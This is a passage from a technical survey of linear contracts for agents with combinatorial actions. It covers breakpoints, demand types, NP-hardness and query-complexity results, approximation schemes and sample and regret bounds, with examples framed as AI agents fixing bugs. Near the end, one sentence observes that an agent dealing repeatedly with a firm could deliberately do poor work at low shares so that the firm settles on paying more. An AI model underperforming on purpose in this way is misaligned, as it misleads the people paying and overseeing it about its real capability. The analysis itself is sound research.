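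The bound on breakpoints is still n(n + 1)/2. A tie between two sets on the list can now bring in several actions at once, but this also raises the sum of ranks. The other possible change is again to replace one action with a more expensive one.

Every *symmetric* function, which depends only on how many actions the agent takes, is ultra. For example, the reward is symmetric if a release works once any three of five servers have the new version. But some combinations of dependent and independent steps give functions that are not ultra. Suppose a fault can be in a setting or in the way a client and a server communicate. Correcting the setting, updating the client and updating the server each succeed with probability 0.25 on their own. The two updates together succeed with probability 0.75, and correcting the setting always adds 0.25. The split that keeps the updates together totals 0.25 +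 0.75 = 1, while the other two splits each total 0.75, so the triplet condition fails. This example scales a function that Baldwin and colleagues use to separate the classes.

Feldman and Yashin also allow costs that are not additive, where each action has its own cost and the agent bears a further cost that depends only on the number of actions it takes. An AI agent that rereads its whole transcript before every step has roughly this kind of cost if each step adds about the same amount of text. With these costs, the number of breakpoints is at most n²(n + 1)(n + 2)/2. The method is therefore still polynomial, but it is much less practical, since the bound for fifty actions is about 3.3 million.

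The difficulty of computing the best share can depend on the costs as well as the rewards. Rewards are *budget-additive* when the contributions of the steps add up until they reach a ceiling. With such rewards, finding the best share is NP-hard when each step has its own cost, but Feldman and Yashin give a polynomial-time algorithm that works when the total cost depends only on the number of steps.

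### Steps that make each other more useful

The client and server updates are complements, and the function in that example is supermodular. Two groups showed in 2023 that supermodular rewards are tractable. Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues assumed additive costs and gave the example of a health-care startup that pays a consultancy to train a prediction model. The training is more effective if the consultancy's data team has cleaned the data first. Dütting and colleagues also allowed submodular costs, where taking one action never raises the cost of another. Their examples were infrastructure actions, such as buying a computer or learning a new technology. In a software task, setting up a test environment can lower the cost of later checks and make them more useful.

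Suppose correcting the setting costs 0.15, updating the client 0.10 and updating the server 0.17. The agent would need a share of 0.40 to update the client alone and 0.68 to update the server alone. Together the two updates cost 0.27 and succeed with probability 0.75, so the agent makes both once its share reaches 0.27/0.75 = 0.36. It also corrects the setting once its share reaches 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. The principal's payoff is 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48 at the first breakpoint and 0.40 at the second, so it offers a share of 0.36.

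No action ever leaves the agent's choice in this example, and the same is true whenever rewards are supermodular and costs submodular. Let S be the agent's choice at a share α and S′ its choice at a higher share α′. Suppose the agent drops some group of actions R on the way, so that R is in S but not in S′. Write f(R | T) and c(R | T) for the reward and the cost that R adds to a set T. Then

α′f(R | S′) − c(R | S′) ≥ α′f(R | S ∩ S′) − c(R | S ∩ S′) ≥ αf(R | S ∩ S′) − c(R | S ∩ S′) ≥ 0.

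The first step holds because S′ contains S ∩ S′, and adding R to the larger set raises the reward by at least as much, and the cost by at most as much, as adding it to the smaller one. The second holds because α′ is the higher share. The third holds because the agent preferred S to S ∩ S′ at the share α. So the agent would lose nothing by adding R to S′, and an agent that breaks ties in favour of the larger set would have included R.

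As the agent's share rises, each set of actions it chooses therefore contains the one before. Every breakpoint permanently adds at least one action, so a project with n actions has at most n breakpoints.

Computing the agent's best response takes more work than with gross substitutes. The agent's utility αf(S) − c(S) is supermodular, so maximising it is the same as minimising a submodular function, which known algorithms do in polynomial time. The algorithm that Dütting and colleagues cite takes on the order of n⁷ steps. Supermodularity fails if even two test suites catch some of the same errors.

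### One picture for all the classes

Each of these results originally had its own proof. Baldwin and colleagues unified them in 2026 using *demand types*, which Elizabeth Baldwin and Paul Klemperer had developed to study when markets have an equilibrium. The approach starts from the previous section's picture of a ray crossing borders in the space of prices.

The change in the chosen set when prices cross a border can be written as a vector, with +1 for each action that enters, −1 for each action that leaves and 0 for the rest. This vector is perpendicular to the border, so the border's direction determines the change. A demand type is the set of all reward functions whose borders have directions from a given list, so it specifies which changes are possible anywhere in price space.

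| Class | What can change at a single border | Most breakpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | One action enters or leaves, or one replaces another | n(n + 1)/2 |
| Supermodular | Any number of actions enter together or leave together | n |
| Gross substitutes and complements, extended (GSC+) | At most two actions change | n(n + 1)/2 |
| All substitutes and complements (ASC) | Any number enter together or leave together, or one replaces another | n(n + 1)/2 |

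ASC is new, and it contains all the other classes in the table as well as the ultra functions. The sum of ranks gives its bound on breakpoints. Costs rise along the ray, so a group of actions that changes together must be entering, and a replacement must be more expensive than the action it replaces. Either way the sum goes up. (If the ray passes through a point where several borders meet, a small change to the costs moves it away.)

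This settles only the number of breakpoints. Baldwin and colleagues give a method for finding the best response when the list of possible changes is short enough to write down. It starts with prices so high that the shopper buys nothing, then moves them to their actual values one action at a time. After each move, the new best choice is either the old one or a set that differs from it by a change on the list, so the algorithm compares only those. With GSC+ and fifty actions, it compares at most 1,276 sets after each of fifty price changes, or about 64,000 value queries per best response. For ASC in general the list is exponentially long, but the method works for ASC functions in which at most a fixed number of actions can enter or leave together.

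GSC+ extends a class that Ning Sun and Zaifu Yang introduced in 2006. In their version, the actions form two groups, with substitutes inside each group and complements across them. A bug fix fits this structure less well than it seems to, even though one group could hold several ways to diagnose the fault and the other several ways to repair it.

Suppose a patch succeeds with probability 0.4 if the agent has read the logs, 0.6 if it has reproduced the fault and 0.65 if it has done both. The project can succeed only if the agent writes the patch and takes at least one of the two diagnostic steps. At prices of 0.02 for the logs, 0.20 for reproducing the fault and 0.42 for the patch, the shopper gains only by buying all three steps, and the gain is 0.01. If the price of the logs rises to 0.04, the shopper buys nothing. It gives up reproducing the fault because reading the logs became more expensive,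 although the two are supposed to be substitutes. GSC+ does not allow this function either, because the shopper drops three actions at once.

It does belong to ASC. If the costs are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.06, the agent behaves as follows:

- at a share of 0.2 it begins to read the logs and write a patch;
- at 0.3 it reproduces the fault instead of reading the logs;
- at 0.4 it goes back to the logs as well.

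The principal's payoffs at these shares are 0.32, 0.42 and 0.39, so it should offer 0.3. The function is not submodular, supermodular or ultra, so none of the results from before 2026 applies to it. The same reasoning works for one patch and any number of diagnostic steps, as long as those steps are gross substitutes once there is a patch. In that case, the agent can find its best response by running the greedy method as if it were going to write the patch, then checking whether the result is better than doing nothing.

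Baldwin and colleagues conjecture that no larger demand type guarantees a polynomial number of breakpoints, if the rules treat all actions alike and stay the same as the number of actions grows. The next simplest change would replace two actions with two others, which can lower the sum of ranks. Suppose five actions cost 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Replacing the third and fourth with the first and fifth raises the cost from 24 to 34 but lowers the sum of ranks from 7 to 6. Cheap actions can then return repeatedly, like the digits of a binary counter. Baldwin and colleagues constructed rays on which the number of such crossings grows faster than any polynomial. This does not prove the conjecture, because their functions may have borders of forbidden kinds elsewhere in price space.

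Demand types do not help with *coverage functions*, where each step removes a set of possible causes and f is the total probability of the causes removed. These may be the most natural way to describe a bug fix with overlapping steps. The example with reverting and debugging and the one with the logs, the tests and the rewrite are both coverage functions, but only the first is gross substitutes. Baldwin and colleagues show that for any two separate groups of actions, some coverage function has a border at which one group replaces the other. The smallest demand type that contains all coverage functions therefore allows almost any change and gives no useful bound on the number of breakpoints.

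## Why the best share is hard to find when actions overlap

Coverage functions are a special case of submodular functions, the general class for steps that overlap. Researchers have proved four negative results about finding the best share when rewards are submodular. The results concern the number of breakpoints, the difficulty of the agent's own choice, finding the exact best share when an oracle supplies that choice, and finding an approximately best one.

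### A breakpoint for every set of actions

In their 2021 paper, Dütting and colleagues built a coverage function with 2ⁿ − 1 breakpoints, one for every non-empty set of actions. They started with one action and added the others one at a time. Each new action is far more effective than all the earlier ones together, and overlaps with them so much that they add little once the agent has taken it.

In a two-action example of the construction, checking the settings fixes the bug with probability 0.08 and costs 0.004, while rewriting the module fixes it with probability 0.8 and costs 0.08. Doing both raises the probability only to 0.808, because the rewrite removes most of the faults that the check would have caught. As its share rises, the agent starts checking the settings at 0.05, switches to the rewrite at about 0.106, and does both at 0.5.

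A third action produces seven breakpoints. The agent first goes through the same three sets at one hundredth of the original shares, then switches to the new action alone. Finally, it goes through the three old sets again, each combined with the new action, at the original shares. Every further action doubles the number of breakpoints and adds one.

Listing all the breakpoints is infeasible here, but finding the best share is easy. It is always the share at which the newest action enters, because the firm then gets nearly all the available reward for a small payment. With two actions, the firm's payoffs at the three breakpoints are 0.076, 0.716 and 0.404, and the newest action enters at the second. The ratio of the highest breakpoint to the lowest also grows extremely fast, from 10 with two actions to 1,000 with three and 10⁵¹¹ with ten.

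### When the agent's own choice is hard

The same paper proved that finding the exact best share is *NP-hard* for submodular rewards. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known ones. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, but this assumption, written P ≠ NP, is unproved.

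The proof uses *subset sum*, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly a given target. The rewards are budget-additive, meaning that the steps' contributions add together until they reach a ceiling. Suppose three steps contribute 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 to the chance of success, with a ceiling of 1, and each costs one hundredth of its contribution. No step is worth taking at a share below 0.01. At 0.01 the agent breaks even on any combination that stays within the ceiling, and it breaks the tie in the firm's favour by taking the first two steps. They succeed with probability 0.9, and the firm keeps 0.891. At a share of 0.02 the agent is willing to exceed the ceiling. It takes the first and third steps, which always succeed, and the firm keeps 0.98.

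If the first step contributed 0.3 instead of 0.4, the contributions of the first and third steps would add up to exactly 1. The agent would take both steps at a share of 0.01, and the firm would keep 0.99. So 0.01 is the best share if some of the contributions add up exactly to the ceiling, and otherwise the firm should pay more. An algorithm that always found the best share would therefore solve subset sum.

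These examples have at most two breakpoints, so listing the breakpoints is easy. Feldman points out that the hard part is working out what the agent would do at each share. If an oracle could answer that question, the firm would need at most five queries.

The firm loses very little if it doesn't solve the problem. Let Z be the target in the subset-sum problem, which was 10 in the example. If the firm offers a share of 1/Z, the agent always reaches the ceiling, and the firm gets at least Z/(Z + 1) of its best possible payoff. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, because dynamic programming, a standard technique, solves it quickly for small ones. With a target in the billions, the firm would lose less than a billionth of its best possible payoff.

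### One good set among exponentially many

The 2021 paper left open whether the problem becomes easy once an algorithm can make demand queries, which reveal the agent's choice at any share. *The Query Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024; later titled *When Contracts Get Complex*) showed that any algorithm that always finds the exact best share for submodular rewards needs exponentially many demand queries.

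The proof begins with a job in which the firm gets the same payoff at every breakpoint, a property called *equal revenue*. A version with two actions, which cost 0.2 and 0.4, looks like this:

| Share | Agent's choice | Chance of success | Cost | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | First action | 0.400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.707 | Second action | 0.683 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.787 | Both | 0.937 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

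In the general construction, each action costs twice as much as the one before, so no two sets have the same cost. As the share rises, the agent goes through all the sets in order of cost. (The published rewards differ slightly from the ones here, because they give the firm something even if the agent does nothing.)

Now suppose that one secretly chosen set has a slightly higher chance of success than the construction gives it. The algorithm then has to find the share at which the agent chooses that set, because it is the only best share. A value query detects the increase only if it is made on exactly that set, so an algorithm that uses only value queries needs at least 2ⁿ⁻² of them on average.

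A demand query compares all the sets at once, but the construction has a second property, *sparse demand*, that limits how much this helps. At any prices, at most 2(n + 1)(n + 2) sets are close enough to the best that the small bonus could make one of them the shopper's choice. An algorithm can work out which sets these are without any queries, since it knows everything about the job except where the bonus is. It can then answer the demand query itself by making one value query for each of these sets, so a demand query gives no more information than that many value queries. With fifty actions, the limit is 5,304 sets out of more than a quadrillion, so the algorithm needs about 53 billion demand queries on average.

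This result holds even with unlimited computing power, because the algorithm lacks information, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP. It also does not require infinitely precise numbers, since the problem is just as hard when rewards are rounded to a number of digits polynomial in n.

But the firm again has little to gain from finding the secret set. The rewards in the construction grow so large that, after rescaling them to probabilities, the firm's payoff is below 2⁻ⁿ at every breakpoint. With twenty actions, the firm keeps less than a millionth of the value of a success, and finding the secret set would increase that by only a tiny fraction. Deng and colleagues showed that on jobs of this kind an algorithm needs exponentially many queries only if it must get within a relative error of about 2⁻ⁿ.

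Demand queries do help a great deal on other jobs. The 2024 paper describes one in which at most one special combination of half the steps works better than the others of its size. Two demand queries are enough to find the best share. An algorithm with only value queries has to test these combinations one by one, and a job with twenty steps has 184,756 of them. If the special combination exists, it raises the firm's payoff by roughly a tenth, which the firm could lose by choosing the wrong share.

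### When even a rough answer is out of reach

An algorithm limited to value queries may not find even a roughly right share. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2023) proved in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction, however small, of the best payoff when rewards are submodular. This holds even for coverage functions, and even if the firm has a full list of the possible causes and knows which steps remove each one.

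The hardness proof builds on a 1998 result by Uriel Feige. Suppose a bug has many equally likely causes, and each step removes a fraction 1/k of them. Feige showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some k steps remove all the causes without overlapping from the case where every choice of k steps misses about 37% of the causes or more.

Ezra and colleagues extended this to sets of other sizes and turned it into a contract. The steps cost almost as much as they contribute, so the agent takes them only if its share is very close to 1 and they hardly overlap. Suppose the steps become worth taking at a share of 0.9999. If k of them fit together perfectly, the agent takes all k at that share and succeeds at least half the time. If no k steps fit together this way, it takes almost none.

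At this point an algorithm could offer 0.9999 in both situations without distinguishing between them, because the resulting payoff is hard to calculate. Ezra and colleagues therefore added another action, which always adds 1/2 to the chance of success but which the agent takes only at a share of 0.999999 or more. The firm should offer less than that share if the k steps fit together, and exactly that share if they do not. In either situation, the wrong decision leaves the firm with less than 12% of its best payoff, so an algorithm that guaranteed 12% of the best payoff would solve Feige's problem. Moving both shares closer to 1 gives the same result for any smaller percentage.

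The paper has a stronger result for a larger class of rewards. A function is *XOS* if it is the maximum of several additive functions. For example, suppose the firm can either roll back the software, which works with probability 0.4, or release a new version. Updating the parser and updating the cache each add 0.3 to the new version's probability of working. The firm uses whichever option is more likely to work. When the rollback is available, updating the parser adds nothing unless the agent has also updated the cache, in which case it adds 0.2. This reward is therefore XOS but not submodular.

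A function is *subadditive* if f(S ∪ T) ≤ f(S) + f(T) for all sets S and T, meaning two sets together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Every submodular function is XOS, and every XOS function is subadditive, but some subadditive functions are not XOS. One example is the probability that a three-step job succeeds, if that probability is 0.5 when any one or two steps are done and 1 when all three are done.

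For XOS rewards, and so for subadditive ones too, no polynomial-time algorithm with value queries can guarantee a payoff within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the best, for any ε > 0, unless P = NP. The proof treats the actions as points in a network, with some pairs linked, and raises the reward when the chosen actions form a *clique*, meaning that every two of them are linked. The firm has two reasonable shares to choose from. At the lower share, the agent takes a clique of known size that Ezra and colleagues added to the network, and at the higher share it takes the largest clique in the network. The higher share is better only if the largest clique is much larger than the added one.

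Someone with an algorithm that finds good shares could estimate the size of the largest clique by repeating this with added cliques of different sizes. If the algorithm's payoffs were within a factor ρ of the best, the estimate would be within a factor of 4ρ² of the true size. Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman had shown that estimating this size within a factor of n^(1 − ε) is NP-hard. The limit for contracts is about √n because the error factor for the clique estimate grows with the square of ρ.

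### How realistic the hard cases are

All four results describe the worst case, and none of them shows that an ordinary bug fix is hard. A rough answer is also usually easy to get, because the chance of success never falls as the share rises. A firm that knows the best share is at most 1/2 can offer 1/2 and be sure of at least half its best payoff, without calculating anything. If it knows only that the best share is at most 0.9, it can offer 0.9 and be sure of at least a tenth of it. A family of jobs can make every fixed fraction of the best payoff hard to guarantee only if it includes jobs whose best shares are arbitrarily close to 1, where the firm keeps almost nothing from each success.

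Still, half the possible profit is a poor result for a business, and thin margins are common. A firm that keeps one cent per dollar on a million small jobs cares a lot whether the right share is 0.98 or 0.99. It also can't easily tell whether its own job is hard, since coverage functions include both very easy jobs and the hard ones that Ezra and colleagues constructed. The results rule out a fast method that works for all coverage functions, so a firm that wants a guarantee has to know more about how its steps combine.

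With a single agent, a fixed budget does not make an approximate answer harder to find, because the firm can offer the highest share the budget allows. But *One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) shows that when several agents each choose among several actions and the firm has a fixed budget, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best result for submodular rewards, even with demand queries.

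### Agents that cannot find their best response

In the subset-sum proof, the agent has to solve an NP-hard problem to find its best response. A real agent might settle for a good but suboptimal set of actions, and then the share that theory recommends may no longer be the best one to offer.

If the agent can find its best response, a firm that can query the agent or run a copy of it effectively has a demand oracle. The firm can then get close to the best payoff with a modest number of queries. The results of Ezra and colleagues therefore matter most when the agent can optimise but the firm can neither query it nor do the same calculation. This might happen if the agent is an AI company with far more computing power than its customer.

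If the agent makes only small mistakes, the firm can still do reasonably well. Deng and colleagues considered an agent whose choice falls short of its best utility by at most τ. For subadditive rewards, the firm can guarantee itself (1 − ε)·OPT − 3τ/ε, where OPT is its best payoff with a perfect agent and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the firm chooses. If OPT is 0.4 and τ is 0.001, the best choice of ε guarantees about 0.33. If τ is 0.01, the guarantee drops to about 0.18, so the firm could lose more than half its payoff to a mistake worth one hundredth of the value of success.

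The agent's mistakes can also help the firm. In the earlier example with the logs, the tests and the rewrite, a greedy agent at a share of 0.9 mistakenly chooses the rewrite. The chance of success is then 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the firm keeps 0.06 instead of 0.05.

Larger mistakes are a more serious problem. The proof that a higher share never lowers the chance of success compares two best responses, so it doesn't apply to an agent that often fails to choose its best response. Such an agent might be less likely to succeed at a share of 0.6 than at 0.5. The firm then can't count on getting half its best payoff by offering 0.5, and it can learn what a share is worth only by trying it.

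## Finding a nearly best share and learning it from data

A firm that can predict the agent's choice at any share can get within a few per cent of its best payoff by trying a modest number of carefully chosen shares. This holds even for a job with a breakpoint for every set of actions.

### Why an even grid can fail

The obvious method is to try shares of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and keep the one with the highest payoff. One of these shares equals the best share α* or exceeds it by less than 0.01. A higher share never lowers the chance of success, so the firm loses at most 0.01 by offering that share compared with offering α*.

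That is a small loss if the best payoff is 0.25. But the best share can be arbitrarily close to 1, which leaves the firm very little. Suppose the agent's only action is to rewrite the module, which always fixes the bug and costs 0.995. The best share is then 0.995, and the firm keeps 0.005. At 0.99 the agent does nothing, and at 1 the firm gives away the whole reward, so the firm earns nothing from any share on the grid. A finer grid would work for this job but fail on one that costs 0.99999.

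A geometric grid avoids the problem. The firm retains a fraction δ = 1 − α of the reward, and each value of δ on the grid is 1 − ε times the one before. With ε = 0.2 the values are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, so the agent's shares α get closer together as they approach 1. At the best share α*, the firm retains δ* and the agent chooses S*. Some grid point δ lies between (1 − ε)δ* and δ*. The agent's share there is at least α*, so its chance of success is at least f(S*), and the firm gets at least (1 − ε)δ*f(S*), which is 1 − ε times its best payoff. In the example, the 24th step gives δ = 0.0047, and the firm gets 94% of the best payoff.

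The grid never reaches zero, so the firm needs a stopping point. Dütting and colleagues found one in 2021 for rewards and costs with k binary digits. Every breakpoint below 1 is then at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the firm can stop once δ falls below 2⁻ᵏ. With twenty digits and ε = 0.2, it tries 63 shares. But writing the same costs with more digits makes the search longer.

### A scheme for any monotone reward

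*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024), by the same group, removes the dependence on digits. It gives an approximation scheme, an algorithm that gets within any chosen fraction ε of the optimum. The scheme works whenever costs are additive and extra actions never lower the chance of success.

The scheme estimates the size of δ* from two quantities. One is the maximum welfare W, which the firm can find by asking what the agent would do at a share of 1. The firm's best payoff is at least W/2ⁿ, because a linear contract always secures at least 1/N of the welfare when the agent has N options, and here the options are the 2ⁿ sets of actions. The other quantity is the cost cⱼ of the most expensive action in S*. Together they give

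W / (n · 2ⁿ · (cⱼ + W)) ≤ δ* ≤ W / (cⱼ + W).

The upper bound holds because the agent must at least break even. The lower bound holds because S* costs at most n·cⱼ, so its reward is at most n·cⱼ + W.

The firm doesn't know which action in S* is the most expensive, so it tries all n. For each, it searches a range whose ends differ by a factor of n·2ⁿ. It searches on a geometric grid, so the number of points grows only with the logarithm of that factor, which is roughly proportional to n. The whole search takes on the order of n²/ε queries, or about 18,400 with fifty actions and ε = 0.1.

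This scheme is consistent with the hardness results for submodular rewards. Finding the exact best share can take exponentially many demand queries, but the scheme only has to get close to it. The results that rule out even a rough answer apply to algorithms limited to value queries, whereas the scheme uses demand queries and so takes the agent's best response as given. Feldman and colleagues showed that the scheme also works when a budget caps the agent's share. If the right grid point exceeds the cap, the firm can offer the cap, which is closer to the best affordable share.

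### When costs can have any shape

The cost of one action is useful only if it helps estimate the cost of the whole set. With additive costs, the most expensive of n actions accounts for at least 1/n of the total. But a set can cost more than the sum of its actions, for instance if an AI agent has to carry the results of every earlier step into the next one. Ten steps that cost 0.01 each alone might then cost 0.5 together. Researchers had left open whether any scheme of this kind could handle such costs, even with additive rewards.

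Deng and colleagues settled the question in September 2026, with help from OpenAI's Codex in developing and checking the proof. Their method allows any nonnegative costs, as long as doing nothing is free, but requires the rewards to be monotone and subadditive. It finds the scale of δ* from the reward of a single action instead of its cost.

It relies on the fact that welfare, W, is at most n times the firm's best payoff, OPT. The argument starts with the agent's utility, which follows the upper envelope and rises from 0 at a share of 0 to W at a share of 1. The envelope's slope at each share is the chance of success there, so W is the area under the graph of the chance of success against the share.

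In the additive bug fix with three causes, we can divide this area by action. The agent corrects the settings at every share from 1/3 up, which contributes 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. Updating the library contributes 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, and rewriting the module contributes 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. The total is 0.4, the maximum welfare. Each contribution is at most the firm's payoff at the lowest share at which the agent takes that action, because that payoff includes the firm's portion of the action's reward. Each of the three contributions is therefore at most OPT, so W ≤ 3 · OPT.

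In general, actions can overlap, appear together, or disappear and reappear. Deng and colleagues group the actions by the share at which they first appear, and count each group as if the agent kept taking it up to a share of 1. With subadditive rewards, this never understates the area. There are at most n groups, so W ≤ n · OPT. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the cost function.

Now let a be the largest reward that any action in S* would earn alone. The reward of S* lies between a and n·a, and OPT = δ*f(S*) lies between W/n and W. Therefore

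W / (n²a) ≤ δ* ≤ min(1, W/a).

The ends of this range differ by a factor of at most n², much less than n·2ⁿ. The algorithm searches it as follows:

1. Find the agent's choice at a share of 1 and calculate W.
2. Find the reward aᵢ of each action on its own.
3. For each action with a positive reward, start at min(1, W/aᵢ) and multiply by 1 − ε until the value has fallen by a factor of n², then take one more step.
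4. Find the agent's choice at each resulting value of δ, and keep the share that pays the firm most.

The grid for one of the actions must contain a value between (1 − ε)δ* and δ*. The search takes on the order of n log(n + 1)/ε queries, regardless of how many digits the costs have or how close together the breakpoints are.

### The search on the bug fix

With ε = 0.2, the grids for the settings and the library start at 1, and the grid for the rewrite starts at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Each grid has eleven more points, but the grids overlap, so the firm tries only twelve different shares besides 1.

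| Firm retains (1 − α) | Agent's share | What the agent does | Chance of success | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | Corrects the settings | 0.3 | 0.192 |
| 0.512 | 0.488 | Corrects the settings | 0.3 | 0.1536 |
| 0.4096 | 0.5904 | Also updates the library | 0.5 | 0.2048 |
| 0.3277 | 0.6723 | The same | 0.5 | 0.1638 |
| 0.2621 | 0.7379 | The same | 0.5 | 0.1311 |
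| 0.2097 | 0.7903 | The same | 0.5 | 0.1049 |
| 0.1678 | 0.8322 | Also rewrites the module | 1 | 0.1678 |

At the last four points the agent takes all three steps and the firm's payoff keeps falling. The best of the twelve shares is 0.5904, which pays the firm 0.2048, or 82% of the optimum of 0.25. The share of 0.488 is just below the breakpoint at 1/2 and pays the firm much less. This is why the argument always rounds the agent's share up.

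The scheme wastes effort on this job, since listing the breakpoints takes seven queries and gives the exact answer. Even with fifty actions and gross-substitutes rewards, listing takes at most 2,551 best responses, while the scheme can take about 3,800 at ε = 0.1. The scheme is worth using when there may be exponentially many breakpoints.

The algorithm also needs actions that have a positive reward on their own. If a fix requires both a patch and a database migration, each action alone has a reward of zero, so the algorithm has no scale to start from. The 2024 scheme handles such jobs when costs are additive, and Feldman notes that it extends to subadditive costs. With arbitrary costs, the question is still open for rewards that are not subadditive.

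### Agents that make mistakes

The best share is a breakpoint, so at that share the agent is indifferent between the set the firm wants and a worse one. At a share of 1/2, an agent that makes a tiny mistake may skip the library update, which cuts the firm's payoff from 0.25 to 0.15. At 0.5904, the library update is worth 0.018 to the agent, so any smaller mistake is harmless. Setting the share above the best one lowers the firm's payoff a little but makes the agent's choice more reliable.

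This is the idea behind the guarantee from the previous section, (1 − ε)OPT − 3τ/ε for an agent that errs by at most τ. Suppose the firm offers a share α above α*, and the agent chooses a set S. Since S is within τ of the best choice at α, and S* is the best choice at α*,

αf(S) − c(S) ≥ αf(S*) − c(S*) − τ

α*f(S*) − c(S*) ≥ α*f(S) − c(S).

Adding these gives f(S) ≥ f(S*) − τ/(α − α*). The more α exceeds α*, the less the agent's mistakes can reduce the chance of success, so the algorithm goes one grid step past the point it would otherwise use. A larger ε widens this margin but gives away more of the reward, so ε appears in both terms of the guarantee.

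The best compromise is ε = √(3τ/OPT), which guarantees OPT − 2√(3τ·OPT). Because of the square root, cutting the agent's error to a hundredth cuts the firm's possible loss only to a tenth. The guarantee falls to zero once τ reaches OPT/12, which is about 0.02 in the bug fix. An imperfect agent is therefore a much bigger problem on jobs with thin margins. If the firm's best payoff is only 0.01, the agent has to be accurate to within 0.0008 for the guarantee to be positive.

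The bug fix does better than these worst-case figures. But the guarantee applies only to the choices the agent made when the firm queried it. An AI model that samples its output at random may choose differently the next time it gets the same offer, and the share that looked best in the search may then earn the firm less.

### Learning from a sample of agents

So far the firm has dealt with one agent whose costs and abilities it could look up, but often it must offer the same share to many agents that differ in both. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the firm has records of N agents drawn at random from the same pool. Each record lists that agent's cost and success probability for every set of actions. The firm picks the share with the highest average payoff over the records. This share is either zero or a breakpoint of some recorded agent,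 so if each agent has at most k breakpoints, the firm needs to compare at most Nk + 1 candidates.

A share can overfit, doing well on the recorded agents by luck. The *pseudo-dimension* measures how much room there is for this. The shares *shatter* a set of d agents if we can fix a target payoff for each agent so that, however the agents are divided into two groups, some share meets every target in the first group and misses every target in the second. The pseudo-dimension is the largest d for which some set of d agents can be shattered.

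The pseudo-dimension is small for linear contracts because a share is a single number. As the share rises, the firm's payoff from one agent jumps at no more than k breakpoints and falls in a straight line between them, so it crosses its target at most about 2k + 1 times. With d agents, the pattern of met and missed targets therefore changes at most on the order of dk times. Shattering the d agents requires all 2ᵈ patterns, so d can grow at most logarithmically with k.

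The firm therefore needs on the order of (1/ε²)(log k + log(1/p)) records to come within ε of the best single share with probability 1 − p. With fifty actions, the base-2 logarithm of k can be 50 if the problem has no known structure. It is about 10 with gross substitutes and below 6 with supermodular rewards and submodular costs. (The paper swaps "submodular" and "supermodular" here.) Dütting and colleagues call this an exponential improvement, which is true as n grows, but with fifty actions it reduces the log k term by a factor of between five and nine.

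Even that improvement often makes no difference. Because the error is an absolute amount rather than a percentage of the best payoff, an even grid of about 1/ε shares is good enough, and log(1/ε) can replace log k. At ε = 0.05, log(1/ε) is about 4, whatever the number of actions. The number of breakpoints therefore matters more for computing the best share than for the amount of data needed.

The factor 1/ε² matters much more, since halving the error takes about four times as many records. No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose a pool has two kinds of agent, one that succeeds half the time at no cost and one that must spend 1/4 to succeed as often. The firm should offer nothing if the first kind is more common and a share of 1/2 if the second is. Finding out which is more common is like finding out which way a slightly biased coin leans, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. A firm whose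 best payoff is 0.005 would need an error well below that, and so at least tens of thousands of records.

### Learning from outcomes alone

Few firms have complete records of their agents' costs and abilities. Usually they see only whether each job succeeded. That is enough to compare shares, because a firm can calculate its payoff at a share from the success rate there. But estimating one success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes nearly 400 jobs, so testing all twelve shares in the bug-fix search would take more than 4,500 jobs, many of them at poor shares.

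Researchers measure the loss from such experiments by *regret*, the difference between the total payoff the firm would have earned over T jobs by offering the best fixed contract from the start and what it actually earned. In the standard model, an agent is drawn at random from the pool for each job. The firm posts a contract, the agent responds, and the firm sees the outcome. Because the firm learns only about the contract it tries, this is a *bandit* problem, a term that comes from slot machines.

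Zhu, Bates and colleagues proved in 2023 that the best achievable regret for linear contracts is about T^(2/3). A standard bandit algorithm can reach it simply by trying an even grid of about T^(1/3) shares. In their 2026 survey, Dütting and colleagues explain that this works because a share slightly above the best one costs the firm only slightly more. Contracts that set a separate payment for each outcome have no such simple, safe adjustment, and regret can grow almost in proportion to T.

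| What the firm sees after each job | Regret with a single share | Regret with a separate payment for each of m outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's costs and abilities | at most about √(T log T) | at most about √(mT log T) |
| Only the outcome | about T^(2/3) | at least about T^(1 − 1/(m + 2)) |

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a firm that wants to lose no more than 0.01 per job on average needs about ten thousand jobs if it sees each agent's costs and abilities, and about a million if it sees only successes and failures. With ten outcomes and a separate payment for each, it could need 10²⁴ jobs. A firm that has to learn by trial therefore has a strong reason to use a single share, even when a more detailed contract would pay better once the firm had learned it.

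The bad case for detailed contracts arises even with one fixed agent, but it requires the number of actions to grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Bacchiocchi and colleagues showed in 2024 that learning is much faster when the agent has only a few actions. This result helps little with combinatorial jobs, because every set of steps counts as a separate action.

All these results assume that the agent responds to each contract as if it were the only one. An agent that deals with the same firm repeatedly has a reason to do poor work at low shares while the firm is experimenting, because the firm may then conclude that only a high share is worth offering.

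## Several outcomes, unlisted actions and flawed measures

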